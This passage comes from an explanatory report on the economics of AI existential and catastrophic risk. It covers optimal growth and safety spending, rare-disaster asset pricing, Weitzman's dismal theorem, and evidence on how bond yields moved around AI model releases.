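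When both kinds of hazard are present, the safest pace can lie in between. In the table, if the danger of each step is proportional to speed, five years is the best schedule, and both 2.5 and ten years are worse. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it says that this rate is positive whenever there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy in the model, but it doesn't show whether AI is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

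Their strongest results also assume a planner who correctly balances consumption against safety. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from declining as the Kuznets curve predicts.

### Putting numbers on a slowdown

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, applies state and step hazard to a single AI company during a rapid takeoff. Most of the numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Kokotajlo's scenario. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of losing control of the AI during that time. The group also proposes capping the risk at, for example, 1% a month per company, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan adds the assumption that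 computing power doubles every six months, along with assumptions about how research responds to it.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below a ceiling close to that cap and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Without safety research, the final AI system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30 months (18 plus 12), so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30).

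Gan recommends doing safety research first and developing AI afterwards. A company that waits a year has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the value of the AI services they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years.

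The 8% is derived, but it depends on the 75% that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and on an assumed rate of progress in safety. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing AI down, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it drops to 14%. In both cases, safety research removes about half of the total hazard. A reader who thinks that losing control is much less likely could keep that fraction and discard the 51%, but the fraction also depends on untested assumptions about research.

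### Why companies and governments may spend too little

Removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 to each American, or about $34 trillion in total. For shareholders of a company valued at $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its IPO, the same reduction protects $15 billion of share value, less than 1/2,000 of that total. A company that considered only its own share price would therefore do far too little to reduce the risk, even if its managers agreed with Jones about every probability. Its managers would also fear losing customers to a less careful rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide resources between speed and safety, and concludes that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology.

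Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a corrective tax that charges each user for the expected damage to everyone else. In their example, the most harmful sectors cause damage worth five times their output after a disaster, but the companies using the technology bear less than half of it. With 2.6% growth, the tax on those sectors would start at about 99% of what they could produce with the new technology, which is close to a ban. If the government can't set a different tax for each sector, it can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower. Jones suggests a simpler tax on AI chips that would pay for safety research.

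Governments have a similar incentive problem, because other countries benefit from their safety spending without paying for it. Jones's calculation already counts only American lives, so this problem can't justify doing nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds, while 1% of US GDP is roughly $290 billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite the estimate, think it is probably far too low as a measure of all safety efforts, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work that people do mainly for other reasons.

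Some AI researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so even if all of it counted as research, a third would be only about 0.3% of GDP. In Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend is almost never both positive and this small.

### What a dollar of safety buys

All of these spending figures depend on how much risk the money removes, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured this. During the pandemic, people could see that staying at home reduced infections. Lashkari doubts that it is equally clear what investing in AI safety would involve. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, as Gan notes, so part of the money could speed up the danger it is meant to reduce.

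A break-even calculation avoids guessing how much a safety programme would reduce risk. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, this is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. For someone who puts the whole risk at only 0.12%, the programme would have to remove 70% of it. It is also unclear whether the field, which is small by Ord's estimate, could use $290 billion a year well.

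In Jones's model, people choose one level of spending for the whole period, so the model leaves out the value of starting small. A government could fund a small safety research programme, test whether it makes AI systems measurably safer, and expand it if it does. The early spending would be worth more than the risk it removed directly, because it would also help to estimate η. But researchers may learn little from tests on today's systems about the ones that could cause extinction, and if those are only a few years away, there may be no time to learn before spending on a large scale.

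## Disasters that leave survivors

People who survive a catastrophe are poorer, so each dollar is worth more to them than before. Investors who foresee this will pay more for assets that hold their value in a disaster and require a higher return on assets that don't. A valuation that subtracts only the expected loss of payments omits both effects.

The usual model of these effects was first developed to explain why shares return so much more than government bills. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, reports that this premium has been about seven percentage points a year in the G7 countries. Ordinary fluctuations in consumption explain almost none of it. With γ = 4 and the small fluctuations typical since the 1950s, the premium should be 0.16 points, and γ would have to be 175 to justify seven. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors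 also fear something like another Great Depression, which a few calm decades of data may not contain. The idea received little attention until Barro measured how often such disasters had happened.

### How a possible disaster changes returns

Suppose consumption grows at a steady rate, but each year it has a probability p of falling by a fraction b and never making up the loss. After the fall, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1−b)^(−γ) times as much as it would otherwise have been, where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For a hypothetical AI disaster with p = 1%, b = 30% and γ = 4, the extra unit is worth 0.7^(−4) = 4.16 times as much.

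A safe asset pays one unit next year whatever happens. The possible disaster makes that unit more valuable on average, so investors pay more for it and the risk-free rate falls by about

p × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1] = 1% × 3.16 = 3.2 percentage points.

Shares lose value in the disaster. If dividends fall in line with consumption, shareholders lose an average of p × b = 0.3% a year. Each unit they lose counts 4.16 times, so they need an extra 1.25 points of return in years without a disaster. Of this, 0.30 points only covers the average loss. The rest is the rise in the equity premium:

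p × b × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1] = 0.95 percentage points.

Both effects are proportional to p, so at p = 0.1% they would be a tenth as large. They depend much more steeply on b. Every row of the next table has the same expected loss of 0.3% of consumption a year.

| Yearly probability p | Fall in consumption b | Fall in risk-free rate, γ = 4 | Rise in equity premium, γ = 4 | Rise in equity premium, γ = 2 |
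|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 1.6 points | 0.16 points | 0.07 points |
| 1% | 30% | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.6% | 50% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 19 | 11 | 1.6 |

With γ = 4, a disaster six times as severe and a sixth as likely adds about 70 times as much to the premium. Barro finds the same pattern after allowing for company debt and defaults on government bills. With γ = 4, a premium of seven points requires p to be only 1.0% a year if every disaster halves output, but 13.9% if every disaster cuts it by a quarter.

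The surveys of AI risk don't provide a value of p for this model, because none includes a question about a 30% fall in consumption. Their yearly rates for catastrophes that most people could survive range from 0.03% to almost 5%, depending on the threshold for a catastrophe.

### Why more danger can raise share prices

In the AI example, the risk-free rate falls by more than the premium rises, so the total discount rate on shares, r, falls by 2.2 points. Expected growth, g, falls by only 0.3 points. The gap between r and g narrows by 1.9 points, which raises the value of the standard claim from 20 without the disaster risk to 32.4 with it. Barro's calibration also has the odd feature that shares are worth more when disasters are more likely. They sell for 9.7 times earnings if disasters are impossible, 19.6 times if the disaster probability p is 1.7%, and 37 times if p is 2.5%.

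Barro's explanation is that fear of a disaster has two effects on investors. It makes them prefer safe assets to shares, which lowers share prices, and it makes them save more, which raises the price of everything they can save in. With the CRRA formula, also called power utility, the second effect is stronger whenever γ is above 1. (If the danger threatens only one country and its people trade in world markets, share prices there fall, because one country's saving hardly affects world interest rates.)

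Real markets seem to behave differently. *Disaster Risk and Its Implications for Asset Pricing* (Tsai and Wachter, 2015), a review of the field, cites work by Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee, who found that a higher probability of political crises lowers share returns worldwide, especially when the crises are severe.

Power utility gives the wrong result here because it uses one parameter, γ, for both dislike of risk and unwillingness to shift consumption between years. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures willingness to shift consumption. If ψ is 2, a one-point rise in the interest rate makes people plan for their consumption to grow two points faster. Power utility forces ψ to equal 1/γ, so people with γ = 4 have a ψ of only ¼ and save heavily to protect themselves from a poorer future.

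Epstein and Zin proposed preferences in 1989 that allow any combination of γ and ψ. With these, a disaster risk changes r − g by

p × (1 − 1/ψ)/(γ − 1) × [(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1].

| AI case: p = 1%, b = 30%, γ = 4 | ψ = ¼ (power utility) | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | −3.17 points | −1.25 | −0.93 |
| Equity premium | +0.95 | +0.95 | +0.95 |
| Expected growth | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
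| Standard claim (20 without the risk) | 32.4 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

The premium is the same in every column because it depends only on γ. Unless dividends drop much further than consumption, share prices fall only if ψ is above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is. With ψ = 2, the changes in the premium and the risk-free rate almost cancel, so an analyst who left r at 8% and subtracted only the expected loss would get 18.9, which is nearly right, but only by coincidence. A disaster with p = 0.6% and b = 50% has the same expected loss, so this shortcut would again give 18.9, but the correct value is 17.5.

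Separating γ from ψ also helps with disasters that take years to unfold. Critics of Rietz pointed out that US consumption didn't fall by a quarter all at once in the Great Depression. In Tsai and Wachter's example, with γ = 10.5, a 1% chance of a sudden 25% fall justifies a premium of 4.8 points. A 4% chance of a 7% fall, which treats the four years of the Depression as separate small shocks, justifies only 0.31 points. But one bad year in a depression makes another likely, and investors with a high ψ dislike learning that several bad years lie ahead. When disasters unfold gradually in the model and γ = 4, the premium is 0.06 points under power utility and 2.7 points with ψ = 2. Separating the two parameters therefore matters even more for modelling a gradual AI disaster than a sudden one.

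### When the danger changes

With a constant p, the ratio of share prices to dividends would never change. *Can time-varying risk of rare disasters explain aggregate stock market volatility?* (Wachter, 2008) lets p vary, so shares can fall because a disaster has become more likely, even if it never happens. Suppose the AI risk rises from 1% to 2% a year and investors expect it to stay there. With ψ = 2, the standard claim falls 6%, from 18.8 to 17.7. News that an AI system can design dangerous pathogens might have such an effect.

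Gabaix, in *Variable Rare Disasters* (2012), instead varies how much each asset would lose in a disaster. If an asset would lose a fraction d of its value when consumption falls by b, its premium is

p × d × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1].

In the AI case, a data-centre company that would lose 60% has a premium of 1.9 points, twice the market's. A vaccine maker that would gain 20% has a premium of −0.6 points, because its shares act as insurance. If people survive but lose control of their companies to AI, d is 100% and the premium is 3.2 points. These values of d could change from month to month as companies and governments build defences.

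Economists can also use the model to infer p from share prices. Wachter (2020) did this with the price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 and found that the implied probability of disaster peaked at 14% between 1910 and 1945. Such estimates depend on the assumed values of b, γ and ψ, and they can't distinguish AI risk from the risk of war or any other cause.

A first AI disaster could also lower asset prices by more than the direct damage alone would. *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2024) shows that investors who don't know p will raise their estimate of it after a disaster, and may reasonably keep that estimate high for years even if the true risk is low. If a 30% fall in consumption led them to double their estimate of p from 1% to 2%, the price of the standard claim would fall by 34% instead of 30%.

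### What past disasters show

Barro counted 60 falls in output per person of 15% or more in 35 countries during the twentieth century. This implies that each country had a 1.7% chance of such a fall starting in any year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) lowered the threshold to 10% and added data on consumption. They found 95 consumption crises and 152 output crises, which implies an annual probability of about 3.5%. The average fall was 21–22% over three and a half years. With these data, a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 3.5 is enough to explain the equity premium.

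Wars account for the worst cases. NBER's summary of that paper, *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, reports that consumption per person fell by 21% in the United States from 1929 to 1933 and by 58% in France from 1938 to 1945. Barro and Ursúa's explanation of the premium fails without wartime crises. The worst disasters are also the most likely to be missing from the data, because collapsing governments don't collect statistics. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, have no consumption data for the Second World War.

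Government bills are not always safe in a disaster. After inflation, they returned 7.5% a year in the Great Depression, while shares lost 15.3%. In the Second World War, bills lost 18.0% a year, mostly because of inflation, and shares lost 13.5%. Barro therefore assumes that bills lose as much as shares in 40% of disasters. In the AI case, this assumption cuts the premium of shares over bills from 0.95 to 0.57 percentage points.

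Recoveries reduce it further. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimate in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* that the average disaster takes six years to reach its low point, about 30% below the peak, and that roughly half of the loss is later reversed. The simple model treats the whole loss as permanent.

These data give a reasonable range for b, since an AI disaster would destroy the same kinds of things as a war or a depression. They can't be used to estimate p, because most of the 60 disasters belong to three worldwide events (the two world wars and the Great Depression) and AI caused none of them. A few years without an AI disaster are also weak evidence about p. If p were 1% a year, the chance of seeing no AI disaster in five years would be 95%, and if p were 5%, it would still be 77%.

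### Hanson's reading of the tail

The model's treatment of disasters worse than any on record depends on how fast the probability of a disaster falls with its size. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, measure size by the ratio of normal to disaster consumption, z = 1/(1−b), where b is the fraction of consumption lost. If consumption halves, z is 2. They fit a power law, in which the chance of exceeding z is proportional to z^(−α), so a lower α means a thicker tail.

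A single power law for consumption gave α = 6.27 but predicted too few large disasters. When Barro and Jin allowed a different exponent for falls above 27.5%, they found α = 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.66 to 6.14. Only 22 disasters exceeded the 27.5% threshold. With α = 4.16, a country would lose half its consumption about once in 600 years and 90% of it about once in half a million years.

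In the blog post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, the economist Robin Hanson inferred from an earlier version of the paper that economic downturns don't threaten civilisation. The very largest events account for most of the expected harm only if the tail exponent is two or less, and the estimate was near five. (In the 2011 notation, both numbers are lower by one.)

This is right about the average size of downturns, but risk-averse investors weight each disaster by the value of consumption in it, z^γ. With γ = 4, an α of 4.16 therefore leaves a great deal of weight on the extremes. Hanson also says that epidemics and wars do have long tails. An engineered pandemic resembles those more than it resembles a recession.

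In a later post, *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, Hanson used estimates that the economists Pindyck and Wang had inferred from US data for 1947 to 2008. Those estimates imply a chance of only 1.6 in 100,000 that a single shock destroys more than half of the country's capital within two centuries. As a worse case, Hanson substituted the exponent of 6.27 and got a one-in-a-million chance that a shock destroys 95%. But that exponent comes from the power law that Barro and Jin rejected for large disasters. Their better-fitting version gives a still tiny chance, roughly one in 40,000, of a 95% fall in consumption.

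Hanson acknowledges that a curve fitted to ordinary shocks would miss very large disasters if those follow a different pattern. Barro and Jin similarly note that a "super disaster" with a probability of 0.01% a year would have a 61% chance of never appearing in their 5,000 country-years of records. The fitted curve is therefore good evidence that depressions rarely turn into collapses, but it provides no evidence about collapses from a new cause.

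### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If the tail is thick enough, the model gives an infinite equity premium and a risk-free rate of minus infinity. Under the power law, each further halving of consumption is 2^α times less likely but makes an extra unit of consumption 2^γ times more valuable. If α is 3 and γ is 4, each halving is eight times less likely but makes the extra unit sixteen times more valuable. Each halving therefore adds twice as much to the unit's expected value as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Barro and Jin's confidence interval for α includes values below 4, so the data can't exclude this case when γ is 4.

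Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that such tails are hard to avoid. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate fattens the tails. The probability of an extreme fall then declines as a power of the fall in log consumption, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with it. However many observations people have, the rise in value eventually outweighs the decline in probability. Taken literally, this result, known as the dismal theorem, means that society should give up almost everything it has to secure one more unit of consumption in the worst futures.

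The replies attack different assumptions:

- **Bounded utility.** The infinity arises because power utility with γ of 1 or more has no floor as consumption approaches zero. Its behaviour far from today's consumption is hard to believe. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and γ is 4, the formula makes life no better than death once consumption falls by 63%. For an average American that leaves about $15,000 a year, and many people live on less without preferring death. A floor under utility and a limit on the value of an extra unit would remove the infinity.
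- **A finite value of life.** People accept small risks of death for money, so they put a finite value on their lives. An infinite loss would imply that no payment could make even the tiniest risk acceptable.
- **Learning.** William Nordhaus, an early critic of the theorem, objected that it assumes society cannot learn and act in time. People who see a danger growing can change course before the worst happens. The theorem also needs a prior belief that allows the bell curve to be arbitrarily wide, and a firm upper limit on its width would make the expected loss finite.

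The first two replies seem to rule out a literally infinite value, but the finite value that remains depends on the limit placed on the size of the fall. With α = 3 and γ = 4, ruling out falls of more than 99% instead of more than 90% raises the expected value of an extra unit in a disaster about elevenfold. An analyst cannot determine the right limit from data. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities, and he appears to be right on the narrower point that the answer depends heavily on this limit. The learning reply is also weaker for AI than for climate change. Warming takes decades, whereas a powerful AI system could do its damage before anyone had studied one like it.

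Barro and Jin give another answer, based on the equity premium. In their basic formula, any chance that consumption falls to zero (b = 1) makes the premium infinite, yet the observed premium is about five percentage points after they adjust for company debt. They point out that the formula compares shares with a risk-free asset, and no asset can deliver consumption once the world has ended. If the safe asset loses as much as shares do, that outcome adds nothing to the premium. *Pricing existential risk*, a 2022 Oman Observer column on nuclear war, similarly notes that even triple-A debt would default.

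### Which AI events fit the model

According to UFM's *Financial Markets and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Barro sorts economic disasters into wars, financial crises and pandemics. Plausible AI disasters fall into similar groups.

A financial collapse, perhaps caused by many AI trading systems failing at once, fits this category best. The Great Depression is a precedent for the size of the fall and for how shares and government bills would perform.

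An **attack on infrastructure**, such as power grids or payment systems, counts as this kind of disaster if the damage is large and lasting. Engineers might repair a grid within months, and the permanent loss b would then be small. A larger attack could resemble a war, in which case government bonds might lose value along with shares.

The model fits an **engineered pandemic** only in part, because it counts consumption and ignores deaths. If a pandemic killed a tenth of the population and permanently cut the survivors' consumption by a tenth, the equity premium would rise by only 0.05 points with p = 1% and γ = 4. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the loss from the deaths is more than six times the loss from lower consumption. The small premium may be correct for shares, but it would be a poor guide to how much society should spend on prevention.

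Other AI risks need different models. Average consumption can rise during displacement, so Barro and Ursúa's data, which use national averages, would not show a disaster. Disruption of a single company hardly changes average consumption. Fear of extinction raises the risk-free rate, whereas fear of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers it.

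## Interest rates under explosive growth and extinction risk

People are less willing to save if they fear extinction, because they may not live to use the money, or if they expect to become rich, because they will need it less. In either case, interest rates have to rise before they will lend. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish concluded that long-term interest rates should show whether investors take either prospect seriously.

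### The interest-rate equation

Suppose a household can give up one unit of consumption today in return for e^r units next year, where r is now the risk-free rate after inflation. Consumption will have grown by a factor of e^g by then, which multiplies the value of an extra unit by e^(−γg). Time preference multiplies it by e^(−ρ), and the chance of being alive to consume anything is e^(−h). The household is content with its saving when the trade neither helps nor hurts it:

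e^r × e^(−γg) × e^(−ρ) × e^(−h) = 1,

which gives

r = ρ + h + γg.

If r were lower, people would want to save less or borrow more, and r would rise until there were enough lenders. Economists call the equation without h the Ramsey rule. With log utility (γ = 1), a time preference ρ of 1% and growth of 1% a year, r is 2%. If growth rose to 30%, r would be 31%, or 61% with γ = 2.

A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises r by one percentage point, whatever the values of γ and g. By the rare-disaster formula, the same chance of a lasting 30% loss that people survive lowers r by 3.2 points if γ is 4, and by 1.0 if γ is 2. With γ at 4, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would raise r only if a catastrophe had more than a 76% chance of causing extinction. The Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone at 30%. If the other 70% of catastrophes caused a lasting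 30% loss for the survivors, r would fall by 1.9 points.

### What Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applied this reasoning to the debate about when transformative AI will arrive. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) The paper considered two extreme outcomes: aligned AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI that kills everyone. If investors had expected either within 30 years, long-term real interest rates should have been very high, but they were low. So either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong.

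They preferred interest rates to share prices because the effect on shares is unclear. Extinction makes shares worthless. Growth raises profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them, and if γ is above 1, that rate, r, rises by more than g. A government might also seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, or the company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

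Their fuller paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), shows that the result also holds in models where people cannot borrow freely or where generations overlap. It describes two exceptions, in which growth might not raise interest rates but extinction risk still would. If AI creates wonderful new goods, an extra unit of consumption may stay valuable however rich people become. And if people care only about how much they consume relative to others, growth that raises everyone's consumption equally gives nobody a reason to save less. A reply in the forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts the point about new goods. It still treats a low rate as evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, because investors probably expect extra money to matter less to them once they are rich.

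Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies measured real rates, usually by subtracting an inflation estimate based on past inflation from nominal rates. They instead used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Real rates were 0.60 to 0.65 percentage points higher where expected growth was one point higher. The difference was only 0.19 points in a broader sample of up to 89 countries, where they measured real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They put more trust in regressions of changes in real rates on changes in expected growth. In those, when expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average.

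These are correlations, and a planned causal test based on patent announcements was still in progress in 2023. Expected growth also explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) reports that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' work still finds a positive link between real rates and both expected and realised growth.

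If the true value of γ were 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, half as much as log utility implies but still far beyond anything in the data. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only 1.6 points, which other influences could easily hide. Halperin makes much the same argument in an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). When it was recorded in March 2026, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range. He thinks this yield shows that markets are not confidently forecasting 30% growth in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even 20, but says that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

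### Why relative prices don't reveal extinction risk

A bond's price depends on the stochastic discount factor (SDF), which is what a unit of consumption in each possible future is worth to investors today. For a payment due in T years it is

M_T = e^(−ρT) × (c_T/c₀)^(−γ) × S_T,

where S_T is 1 if humanity is still alive and 0 if it isn't. The price of any asset is the expected value of M_T times the payment. Extinction makes M_T zero, so whatever an asset might have paid in that future adds nothing to its price.

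Suppose an inflation-linked bond due in ten years sells for 0.80 and an ordinary bond due on the same day sells for 0.60. If investors come to expect a 10% chance of extinction before then, and change no other belief, the prices fall to 0.72 and 0.54. The ordinary bond still costs three-quarters as much as the inflation-linked one.

Comparing the prices of assets that pay at different dates gives some evidence about extinction risk, because the risk lowers the value of later payments more. A permanent hazard of 1% a year takes 10% off the price of a ten-year bond and 26% off that of a thirty-year bond. But explosive growth has a similar effect. If everyone could have whatever they wanted, an extra unit of consumption would be worth nothing, and M_T would again be zero. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat extinction and unlimited abundance as a single event, the date after which asset payments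 stop mattering. Bond prices cannot show whether investors expect extinction or abundance.

### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with inflation, fell too. Yields should have risen if AI news made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. The declines started 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders test models early.

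Whether a release brought good or bad news about the pace of AI was judged by the change in the median Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 of the 30 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

Many other things moved bond markets in those years, so two tests estimated how often chance alone would produce such declines. A permutation test replaced the real dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times. A time-shift test kept the dates and moved the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, to allow for labs timing their releases in response to one another. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect.

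| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fall in the weeks right around a release is fairly strong, at least for these 17 releases, but the evidence that the fall lasts six weeks is weaker. A third test ranks releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. The two rankings agree well over the shorter window (a correlation of about 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries), but over the longer one the agreement could easily be chance.

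Yields still fall around the 17 releases when any one, two or three dates are left out, though some of these omissions make the result statistically insignificant. Leaving out dates tests whether a few unusual events produced the result. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. At long maturities, the result holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It also holds when the releases are compared with random draws from the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation and jobs reports, and Treasury auctions. Adding releases by Meta and DeepSeek weakens the result but doesn't change its direction.

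The sixteen release dates in 2025 are a useful check, because Andrews and Farboodi had already reported falling yields in an earlier version that covered only 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few of them. The full sample has 30 windows of about twelve weeks each in little more than three years, so they overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi separate the effects by assuming that every release in a group moves yields in the same way and that the effects add up. PIMCO, a large bond investor, also found in its own event study that long-term yields tended to fall (PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*), but that study covers many of the same months and so adds little independent evidence.

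### Slower growth or less danger

If r = ρ + h + γg describes the bond market, a fall in r means that investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of extinction or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi estimate the size of each change, using yields for years more than a decade ahead and γ = 2. The average release lowered these yields by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. This could mean that expected growth fell by 0.049 points a year, or that the yearly chance of extinction or abundance fell by 0.098 points. (A mixture is also possible, but they find little sign that growth became more uncertain.)

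Both readings are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Under the first, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, when US output per person has grown by only about 1.9% a year since 1870. Under the second, the yearly chance of extinction or abundance would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would then have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about one in four over ten years, and faster AI progress would have led them to lower that estimate.

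The paper uses the relative prices of bonds due on the same date to test whether the second reading could fully explain the fall in yields. Around releases, ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of about nine years and longer. A change in extinction risk alone could not cause this, so something else must have changed. But lower expected inflation would have caused the same price change. Lower extinction risk may therefore still explain the whole fall in TIPS yields, with lower expected inflation explaining the rest of the fall in ordinary yields.

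Share prices might help identify why interest rates fell, because different causes affect shares differently. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) divides changes in real rates into changes in expected growth, uncertainty and pure discounting, and only the last passes fully through to share prices. A lower extinction hazard works like a pure change in discounting. For the standard claim, a fall of 0.098 points in the hazard h would raise the price by about 2%, while a fall of 0.049 points in growth g, with the interest rate r falling by 0.098, would raise it by about 1%. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, but differences this small are hard to detect in 30 noisy windows.

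### Other explanations for falling yields

The g in the equation is the consumption growth of the people who buy safe bonds, which may differ from the economy's growth. Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), is built on this difference. In it, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds face lower wages and save to protect themselves. With log utility and a time preference of 1%, r would be zero if those households expected their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, however fast total output grew. Chen suggests a related reason for low rates, that investors may fear AI progress as a kind of disaster and pay more for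 both bonds and shares.

An earlier model by the same economist, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), gives nearly the opposite result. In this model, AI takes over the work people do, and households that are richer when this happens control more of the AI labour. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. They accept a low productive return on capital in order to own it, and the interest rate on loans rises well above that return. One-year interest rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to the newsletter publisher Blockworks. The range runs from zero to 16% even though AI automates most work in both models, so one can infer little about AI from the level of interest rates without also knowing who will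 own it.

Andrews and Farboodi describe a more optimistic explanation from the economist Ricardo Caballero, which doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than others do. If good AI news makes them richer, they save more, and some of that saving goes into safe bonds, which lowers yields.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue instead that US government debt is risky and that AI makes it safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig explains that Treasury investors are in effect betting on productivity growth. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and improve the government's finances, so good news about AI should lower the return investors require for lending to the government. The premise that the debt is risky is plausible, since *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) describes how the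 extra price investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has eroded. But if AI's effect on that risk were the main reason Treasury yields fell around AI releases, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the five-year contracts. Corporate bond yields also fell around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen, as it should have if only government debt had become safer.

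Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which a company keeps to itself, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as Andrews and Farboodi report. This fits the idea that the distribution of gains matters. The owner of a closed model can expect to profit from it, whereas competitors and users share the benefit of an open one, so ordinary bond buyers might expect to gain more from open models. The result is harder to reconcile with explanations in which any technical progress lowers yields, including the one based on tax revenue. However, the open models in these years came mostly from Meta and DeepSeek, and investors may have reacted to something else about those companies, such as low prices or competition from China.

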